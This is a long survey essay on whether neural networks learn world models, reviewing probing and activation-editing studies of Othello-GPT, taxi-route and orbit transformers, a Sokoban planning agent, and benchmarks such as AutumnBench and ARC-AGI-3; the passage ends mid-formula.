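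The network's activity satisfies Harding's three conditions for representation unusually well, because it carries information about the board, the network uses that information to choose moves, and the activity can misrepresent the board. After the activity is edited, the network predicts moves that would be legal on the edited board but may be illegal in the game it received. The network has a state representation, which is the weakest of the three senses of "world model".

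### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes did badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work very well if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. These probes classified about 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, while linear probes trained to tell black from white never got above 75%.

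Encoding the board this way is useful because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". It also explains the earlier failure. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's, so to name its colour a probe has to reverse its answer every other move, which a probe with an extra layer can do but a weighted sum cannot.

The discovery made the edits much simpler:

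x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activity at one layer, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square, and α sets the size of the change. Nanda and colleagues added one such vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

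A common objection to probing is that the probe may supply the structure attributed to the network. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers usually decide in advance which facts to look for and train the probe on labelled examples. It can then be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. The black and white example supports part of this objection, because someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network contained little information about the board. Nanda and his co-authors also warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

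*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* similarly argues that linear probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification. It favours sparse autoencoders, which break activity into recurring components without labelled examples, although a person still has to interpret each component. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They also used an unsupervised method, which recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

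The objection that the probe itself works out the board now looks weak for Othello. A linear probe computes only three weighted sums per square, which is far too little to reconstruct a game. Although the edits use the probe's directions, the network alone turns the edited board into legal moves.

### One board or many local rules?

Othello-GPT seems to follow a game using many small rules that it can apply at the same time. It can't update an imaginary board after every move, as people do, because a game has up to 60 moves and information passes through only eight layers, too few for 60 updates in a row.

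*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies only to those squares, and the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other neurons. The neuron is sometimes wrong because it detects whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them. Later layers correct the mistake.

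Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one of the late layers that help to select legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons tied to one line of discs. This cut the probability of a move to a square outside the centre to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, but in 8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore matter where the rules predict they should. But the effect was smaller in most positions, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They mention circuits described by Maar in 2025 that carry changes of ownership from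 move to move and don't fit short rules.

The network may also have ways of finding legal moves without the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appears in an earlier layer than the correct board, and does so more often as the game goes on. Perhaps simple cues are enough by then, since few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Still, edits to the board also worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

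Whether this is an objection depends on what one requires of a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 definition does not specify how the network should compute its encoding of the board, so hundreds of local rules that feed one readable encoding would meet it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and attributes to Othello-GPT a hidden internal model of the rules as well as of the board. That is harder to defend, because the rule of Othello can be stated in one sentence and applies from every square in every direction, whereas the network appears to have learned it in fragments.

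A comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues' post about their findings, argues that the fragments may be close to the best solution available to a network of this design. This is plausible, but it only explains why the network lacks a general rule. Unlike a row of a lookup table, however, a local rule applies to any game in which its pattern occurs, so a fixed set of such rules covers games that were not in the network's training data.

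### What an edit proves

Richens and colleagues classify the Othello result as a representation of the state, not a predictive model. This seems right, although the network is closer to a predictive model than that label suggests. If a researcher adds a possible move to the list of moves given to the network, its activity will encode the resulting board, so the researcher could use it to forecast boards. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move turned over. When they subtracted this signal for a disc and scored the network's predictions against a board where that disc had not turned, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. But nobody has shown that Othello-GPT works out the results of a move before predicting it, and it has no goal that doing so would serve.

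Richens and colleagues also warn that such experiments may be circular. Interpretability researchers count an encoding as a world model if intervening on the encoding consistently changes the system's behaviour. According to Richens and colleagues, this amounts to assuming that the system performs well under interventions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, such a system must have a causal model, so the researchers would be assuming what they set out to show.

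The reply is that Li, Hopkins and their co-authors measured consistency rather than assuming it, and the edits could have failed. The warning still reveals a limit of the method. When researchers turn over a disc in the encoding, they intervene for the network, which never has to detect the change or work out which other squares would be affected. The edits show that the encoding of the board causes the network's predictions, but a causal model would have to represent what causes what in the game.

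### Beliefs laid out in a triangle

Othello-GPT's inputs never show it the board, but the moves determine the colour of every disc, so there is no uncertainty about the board. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied something closer to the two-box task. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from random processes that move between a few hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. Because they knew how each process worked, they could calculate the exact belief state an ideal observer would have after any series of symbols.

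One process has three hidden states. A belief state then consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. A corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for three equally likely states. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate pattern that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues looked for it by fitting a linear map from the transformer's activity to the triangle:

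b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the list of 64 numbers in the final layer, b is the correct belief state, and the researchers fitted W and c. The resulting points reproduced the pattern closely. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map could not have imposed the pattern on arbitrary activity.

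No probe in the two-box task could rule out that the transformer encodes only its prediction of the next symbol. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces binary digits in groups of three. The first two digits are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer at the start of a group and an observer one digit into it should both give even odds for the next digit, but they should have different expectations for the digits after that.

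This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same prediction for the next digit. The transformer encoded more than that prediction. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between their encodings, while differences in next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

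The transformer evidently keeps information needed later, though the probe results could fit either a belief state or an equivalent set of predictions about the longer future, like those of Littman, Sutton and Singh. Shai and colleagues found a state representation that includes uncertainty, as an internal-model account would require for the two-box task. The transformer takes no actions, so the experiment does not test for a model of what actions do.

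Shai and colleagues also say they did not test whether the transformer does anything like Bayesian updating. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues concluded that small transformers perform a restricted version of it, processing earlier symbols in parallel instead of one after another. The processes that generate the training data in these studies are all tiny. Those used by Shai and colleagues have three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues expect that a network trained on language would have to compress its beliefs, because a full belief state would need more numbers than the network has room for.

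A failed probe would also leave open whether a network contains a world model. One transformer, built by hand, predicts the groups of three digits perfectly, although no linear map recovers the belief states from its activity.

### Places, dates and rhymes in language models

Researchers who study large language models usually test for particular facts, because nobody can list the hidden states of everything that people write about. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the best probe accounted for about 90% of the variation. Other probes estimated when historical figures died, when books, songs and films came out, and when newspapers published particular headlines. When the researchers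 left a country out of a probe's training data, the probe's estimates for that country were worse, but still better than chance.

Richens and colleagues count this, too, as a representation of states only. It also differs from the Othello board, which changes with every move, because the location of Paris is a fixed fact that a model can store once. A probe that puts Paris and Lyon in the right places does not show that the model uses those positions when asked how to get from one to the other.

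In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic altered activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin, and they found intermediate activity that stood for Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that before the model begins the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activity can encode a candidate for that line's final word. When they suppressed that candidate, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

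These edits are evidence that a large language model uses facts that appear nowhere in its input or output, and that it sometimes prepares for words it has not yet written. But each edit concerns only a single fact or line, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has recovered anything as complete as the Othello board from such a model.

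### Planning without a built-in model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the network of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent is model-free and learned from 250 million steps of play. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

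The researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction, and whether it would later push a box off that square, and which way. They took the correct answers from the rest of the game. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that the network keeps for one square in one layer, and it did far better than a probe that received the corresponding part of the board. Combined across squares, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

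A route encoded in advance could still be a fixed habit. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. As part of their evidence for evaluation, they give examples in which the encoded route runs into an obstacle and the network replaces it with a longer one. They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. During those rounds, the probes' forecasts of the agent's later behaviour became steadily more accurate, as one would expect if the network was improving its plan.

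To test whether the probe's vectors influence behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. When they edited the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels where the choice was how to push a box, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. The gap is large even allowing for the random vectors' success in the first kind of level, which varied widely between sets, perhaps because a large enough disturbance on the short route can sometimes deter the agent whatever it encodes.

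Of the studies here, this one gives the strongest evidence that a network can learn a predictive model and use it. The encoded plan includes where the agent's actions will move the boxes, and changing the plan changes what the agent does. This closely resembles Craik's organism trying out actions before taking them. But the probes mostly reveal the future the agent is heading for, while a transition function also covers moves the agent would never consider. Bush and colleagues deliberately require only that the agent predict consequences, by whatever method, and they do not extract a general model of how Sokoban works.

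The network's design also helped, because its units form a grid that matches the squares of the board, giving it an obvious place to store a plan. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. In Sokoban, the agent also sees the whole board, so its plans never have to account for uncertainty about where a box is.

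## Can a system perform well with a wrong model of its world?

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves and keeps a usable record of the board. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa describe networks that predict just as well but fail when the task changes slightly, and both conclude that a network can predict well with a poor model of the world. Other researchers have since examined one of these networks and retrained versions of the other, and their explanations of the failures differ.

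### Learning Manhattan from lists of turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gives an origin and a destination, lists the moves between them as compass directions, and ends with an arrival marker. The transformers learn to predict the next item. They are given no map, so they can learn how the city's 4,580 intersections are connected only from the routes.

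The researchers generated three kinds of routes and trained a separate network on each. The first network learned from shortest paths. The second learned from "noisy" shortest paths, which are the shortest after random changes to the length of each street, as if traffic had slowed some streets down. The third learned from random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal move nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. They produced valid routes 96–99% of the time between origins and destinations that had not appeared together in training. The shortest-path network found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

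But legal moves can be easy to predict. A program could play a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full, by picking one of the seven columns at random and keeping no record of the board. It would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns would rarely be full.

The two-box task has a similar problem. Tallies of 1 and 10 both call for the left box, so a system's next choice can't show whether it tells them apart. Its choice after two more "right" readings can, because the tallies would then be −1 and 8, which call for different boxes. A tester may have to look several steps ahead to find out which situations a system distinguishes.

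### Same place, different place

Vafa and his co-authors designed two tests that check moves further ahead. In the same-place test, which they call compression, the tester picks two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is therefore legal after the other. The tester has the network generate 30 continuations of the first route, then checks the probability it gives each of their moves after the second route. The network fails the pair if any move has a probability of 1% or less.

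In the different-places test, or distinction, the two routes lead to different situations, so some continuations are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network treats this way that really are legal only after the first route.

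The researchers also forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move that still allowed it to reach the destination within 100 moves.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next move | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Current intersection, read by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same-place test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
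| Different-places test, precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Different-places test, recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per move | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first two networks are useless to a driver who occasionally misses a turn. The random-walk network handles detours much better, although its success rate with a 75% chance of a detour fell to 51% when the researchers made every detour the legal move it rated least likely.

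The same-place test is very strict because each pair has 30 chances to fail. A network that randomly rejected 2.3% of continuations would fail about half of all pairs. The result also depends on the 1% cut-off. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) builds on this work but describes such thresholds as sensitive and replaces them with a search for sequences that cause the network to make mistakes.

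### A map with impossible streets

To illustrate the scores, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. Their algorithm puts every intersection in its real position and uses real streets as long as a route is legal. When the network makes an illegal move, the algorithm adds a street that would make the rest of the route legal for as long as possible. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

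A few mistakes in following a correct map might also produce false streets. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and changed moves at random, at the network's error rate. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion by looking inside the same network. A driver can make an illegal turn because his map is wrong or because he has lost his place on a correct one, and the turn alone doesn't show which.

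The researchers averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get a pattern for that intersection. By comparing the network's current activity with these patterns, they could identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Then, with the taxi one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its intersection with the pattern for another one that required a move in a different direction. The network chose the right move for the substituted location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections.

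The streets matter more here because a predictive model has to connect a state and an action to the next state. Beckmann and his co-authors inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The random-walk network therefore has a predictive model of most of Manhattan, which is more than anyone has shown for Othello-GPT.

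The network's illegal moves have another cause. Its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap because they share a small part of its activity. The signal for the true location is normally strong enough to dominate, but it weakens when the taxi has already travelled a long way and is still far from its destination. Another intersection's pattern can then interfere, and the network makes a move that would be legal at that intersection.

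Only 0.1% of situations in training had at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go. In rides like those used to reconstruct the map, such situations made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57% of illegal moves. The original check with random errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because it spread the errors evenly.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true location after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with the hardest detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the same-place score rose from 52% to 69%. These gains support their diagnosis, but many failures remain, so either the repair was imperfect or the network had problems besides losing track of its location.

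They also question what the same-place test measures. In each of 146 pairs of routes, the network's activity indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98% to 17%. Pairs seem to have failed because the network got lost later on, not because it didn't recognise that the two routes had led to the same place.

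### Too small a network or too little variety?

Size doesn't explain the failures. Beckmann and his co-authors tested another random-walk network with the same number of layers but about a quarter of the width. It completed 77.5% of the hardest detours, compared with 63.1% for the larger one.

The training data matter much more. The shortest-path data contain no wrong turns, so a single detour produces a list of moves unlike anything in the network's training data. Quantity alone doesn't help much. The noisy data contained about 14 times as much text as the shortest-path data, but the network trained on them did no better. The random-walk data were both the most varied and the largest set, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of variety and quantity.

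Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and his co-authors report that the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% on the same-place test, while the version trained on championship games scored 0%. Good players, like good taxi drivers, avoid most of the situations that would show a model how the game or the city works.

The original conclusion holds up better for the other two taxi networks. Using their method, Beckmann and his co-authors could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy one. Probes for the next intersection were right 24% of the time in the shortest-path network and 12% in the noisy one. But both networks encoded the compass direction from the taxi to its destination, which would help them choose between moves without a full map.

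These low figures are hard to reconcile with the original probe, which identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. Vafa's team trained a classifier on the last layer, while Beckmann's used a simpler method, comparing activity with each intersection's average, which may miss the form in which the location is available. Even so, the weak results for streets and the collapse after detours suggest that these networks found excellent routes without much of a predictive model.

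More varied data would probably correct most of the map. Getting the system to use the map reliably is a separate problem, which might require training it on long rides that are still far from their destination.

### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a trained network learns from a few new examples in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Many rules can fit a few examples, so how a learner generalizes from them shows what it tends to assume, called its inductive bias. For example, someone who knows Newton's mechanics and sees a few numbers attached to a planet's path will look for a rule based on masses, distances and velocities.

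The simplest version of their test uses a walker on a line with five positions. The network has already learned to predict legal moves. The tester labels each position 0 or 1 at random, trains the network briefly on 100 labelled lists of moves, and records its answers for new lists. After repeating this with many random labellings, the tester calculates two scores:

- respecting the state = P(same answer | same position)
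- distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different positions)

On both rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had made only legal moves scored 0.48 and 0.68. It often gave different answers for two lists that left the walker in the same place.

For the main experiment, they simulated planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Then they trained it further to predict forces. Newton's law says

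F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Even with 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law every time. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't help.

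These formulas are good evidence that the predictions were bad, but they don't show that the network contained five laws of gravity. The search always returns a formula, and it will return a strange one if the predictions are poor enough.

The Othello results show that the test can also miss useful things a network has learned about the board. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when both learned to report which colour had more discs, the one trained on moves was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Still, Vafa and colleagues report that types of network with better scores tended to learn new tasks better.

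They suspect that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and his co-authors found the same grouping in the taxi network, but consider it partly an advantage. If two intersections allow the same moves, confusing them does no immediate harm, and the network can often recover its position before the confusion causes an error.

### Kepler without Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the orbit study represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. To an untrained network, the symbols for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than any other two, so it has to learn which positions are close together. In the trained network, the best linear probe accounted for only 86% of the variation in each coordinate. That is enough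 to place a planet roughly, but not to calculate its distance from the sun accurately, as Newton's law requires.

Liu and his co-authors therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until some predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the researchers added random errors to the training inputs to teach the transformers to correct them. The transformers then predicted orbits well but did not encode the forces accurately.

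The decisive change was in how many past positions a network received. With 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the orbit's dimensions less well.

The equation of motion helps to explain this. Over a short time step Δt,

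next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the path in a straight line, and the last one bends it. The acceleration is proportional to the force, so a network given only two positions has to calculate something very close to the force. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and use it to predict the next one, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits have that shape.

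The network that encoded ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to error. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

Their result shows that an ordinary transformer can encode forces, but not that it would apply Newton's law to a new task, because they looked for forces with probes and did not use the inductive-bias test. All their planets also orbited the same sun, so the networks never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

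### Do the results apply to large language models?

Both of Vafa's studies include small experiments on commercial language models. In 2024, the researchers gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. The researchers also described the same set of possible seatings in two ways and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each description. GPT-4 passed this version of the same-place test only 21% of the time, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed 53% of the time. To pass, a model had to give the same answer for both descriptions on each of five statements. If GPT-4's errors were independent, its answers would have differed on 27% of individual statements.

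A 2025 study tested whether OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could work out the force on a planet orbiting a sun. Each model received 450 positions of the planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the outcome times the squared distance is constant, and anyone who noticed this could have completed the list. Most of the models' answers were poor, though the formulas that fitted them were simpler than those that fitted the answers of the network trained on orbits.

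A system can presumably recite Newton's law and still fail to recognise when it applies, and the experiment was meant to reveal this gap. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the language models in both studies are more than a year old. The results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, which would need to be tested separately.

### Is a wrong model still a model?

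Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the universe, yet it predicted the positions of the planets well enough that astronomers used it for more than a thousand years. It was wrong, but it was clearly a model. If a representation must be capable of being wrong, as Harding's conditions say, then inaccuracy alone cannot disqualify an internal model.

People's mental maps are often wrong too. Stevens and Coupe reported in 1978 that people tended to place Reno, in Nevada, north-east of San Diego, in California. Reno is north-west of San Diego, although most of Nevada is east of California. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) uses a planner to model how people search mazes. The planner stores solutions for recurring fragments and rebuilds the whole map from them. The rebuilt map is approximate, so the planner switches to a slower method when its observations contradict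 the map. An internal-model account of intelligence that required a complete and accurate map would exclude people, even though it is meant to describe them.

One sign that a system has a wrong model, rather than no model, is that its mistakes are consistent. A driver who believes that a street runs north will try to take it north whichever way he came. A network that accepts a turn after one route but rejects it after another route to the same place behaves more as if it had many partial rules than one mistaken map. However, the random-walk network shows that inconsistent behaviour can also come from a good map, so this sign is not conclusive without examining the network's internals.

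The network that fits ellipses has a different limitation. It describes each orbit accurately only as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a comet knocked the planet off course, a network that calculates forces could in principle continue from the first two positions after the impact, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using many from the old orbit. A causal model has to predict the effects of an intervention, and fitting an ellipse does this poorly, even though it works well for undisturbed orbits.

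Researchers who build explicit world models disagree about which standard to apply. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls usefulness for later tasks the most robust evaluation. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) looks for evidence that a model has learned the environment's governing structure, to distinguish it from a sophisticated generator. The taxi networks suggest that usefulness is a good standard only if the tasks are varied, because the shortest-path network would have seemed to know Manhattan almost perfectly if it had been tested only on ordinary rides.

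### What the definitions say before and after the detours

If a capability-based definition covers only ordinary routes, the shortest-path network is excellent, and better than the random-walk network if short journeys count. Adding detours to the tasks reverses the ranking, even though the network hasn't changed. Legg and Hutter's formula already covers all computable environments, so the detour test would only correct an estimate of the score. Under Chollet's definition, the network earns little credit for ordinary routes, because they closely resemble its training data, and more for coping with detours that the training data did not prepare it for.

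On an internal-model account, the detour test changes the evidence about the networks but not the definition of intelligence. Before the test, the probe suggested that all three networks had a state representation of the taxi's location. The detours then gave strong evidence that the networks trained on shortest paths lacked a predictive model, and weaker evidence that the random-walk network lacked one. That fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers only systems competent at a wide range of goals and so would not apply to a network that fails after one wrong turn. Beckmann later inspected the random-walk network and found a predictive model, so a supporter of this account who had relied on the reconstructed map would have to revise their verdict.

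The detours provide no evidence about whether the network has a causal model, because they changed the taxi's moves but not the streets. A tester would have to close a street, tell the network, and check whether it routed every affected journey around the closure.

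## Can a test of behaviour show that a system has learned a model?

The taxi networks looked equally good on ordinary rides, and only detours showed which ones relied on patterns learned from shortest routes. A behavioural test can't prove that a system succeeds by using a model, as Block's table shows, but it can make other explanations implausible.

A test of behaviour gives better evidence of a learned model if the environment is new, because then neither the developers nor the training data can have supplied the answers. It also helps if nobody states the rules, so that the system has to discover them by acting. The test should require something the system hasn't practised, since a routine that happened to work during practice may then fail.

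### Explore first, answer questions later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a procedure called WorldTest that meets all three conditions. An agent first explores an environment with no goal and no reward. It can return to the starting state as often as it likes, and it decides when it is ready for the test. It knows what type of question will follow, but not the details. The tester then turns a question about the environment into a new task:

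τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here M is the environment the agent explored, ξ specifies the question, M′ is the changed environment used for the test, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. The score depends only on what the agent does in M′, so WorldTest assumes nothing about the form of the agent's knowledge, and people can take the same test as machines. The questions resemble the "what if" questions that Chen and colleagues treat the ability to answer as sufficient for a world model, but nobody could have prepared the answers to WorldTest's questions without knowing the environment.

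AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds in which coloured cells move, grow or react according to a short program. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like the growth of plants. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. The player can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, wait or reset. Each world comes with three problems:

- Masked frames. The agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is covered towards the end, and picks the correct final contents of the covered part from six options.
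- Change detection. One rule of the world changes during play, and the agent has to identify the first step at which the change shows. It gets partial credit for a late answer and nothing for an early one.
- Planning. The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, this time without resets.

| | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | | 90.2% |
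| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random choices | 16.7% | | 39.9% | |

The gap between a model and a typical participant is almost certainly smaller than the table suggests. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Because many online workers make little effort, the researchers used the 80th percentile of the scores on each problem as the human score. If a problem can only be solved or failed, people get full marks when just five of the 20 attempts succeed, whereas each model had only one attempt.

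The planning scores are also weaker evidence than they look. An agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the models tested except Claude Opus 4.6. The random agent always succeeded in nine of the worlds, so reaching the goal in those worlds is no evidence that a system has learned a world model.

A low score also doesn't show that a model is missing. The researchers gave another agent the program behind each world, which is the best possible predictive model. It still scored well below people on all three kinds of problem. In planning, for example, it searched no more than ten steps ahead.

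### What people did differently

People seem to have used resets and waiting as experiments. Resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of the distinct actions people tried. For each of the five models whose exploration the researchers analysed, the two together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, perhaps with one variation, which is a good way to find out what that variation does. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

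Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show why waiting matters. A blue cell moved when the model pressed the arrow keys, and the model concluded that the left key moved it right and the other three keys moved it left. The model recorded no attempt to wait during exploration. In the test, the cell moved although nobody had pressed anything. Waiting one turn could have revealed this earlier and given the model reason to doubt its rule about the keys.

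While exploring, people also triggered more of the rules in each world's program at least once: 92.5%, compared with between 69% and 83% for the models. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. Warrier and colleagues warn that these results don't prove that better exploration caused the better scores. The models they tested are also fairly old by now. The newest, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026.

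### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the player even less information. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

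The player has to find out what its actions do, work out which states count as winning and then plan a way to reach one. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basics. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

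The designers tried to prevent systems from succeeding without understanding the games. They suspected that two games were too similar if a single program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play was supposed to succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy opening levels. They also kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

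The score rewards efficiency, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence. For each completed level it is

S = (h ÷ a)²

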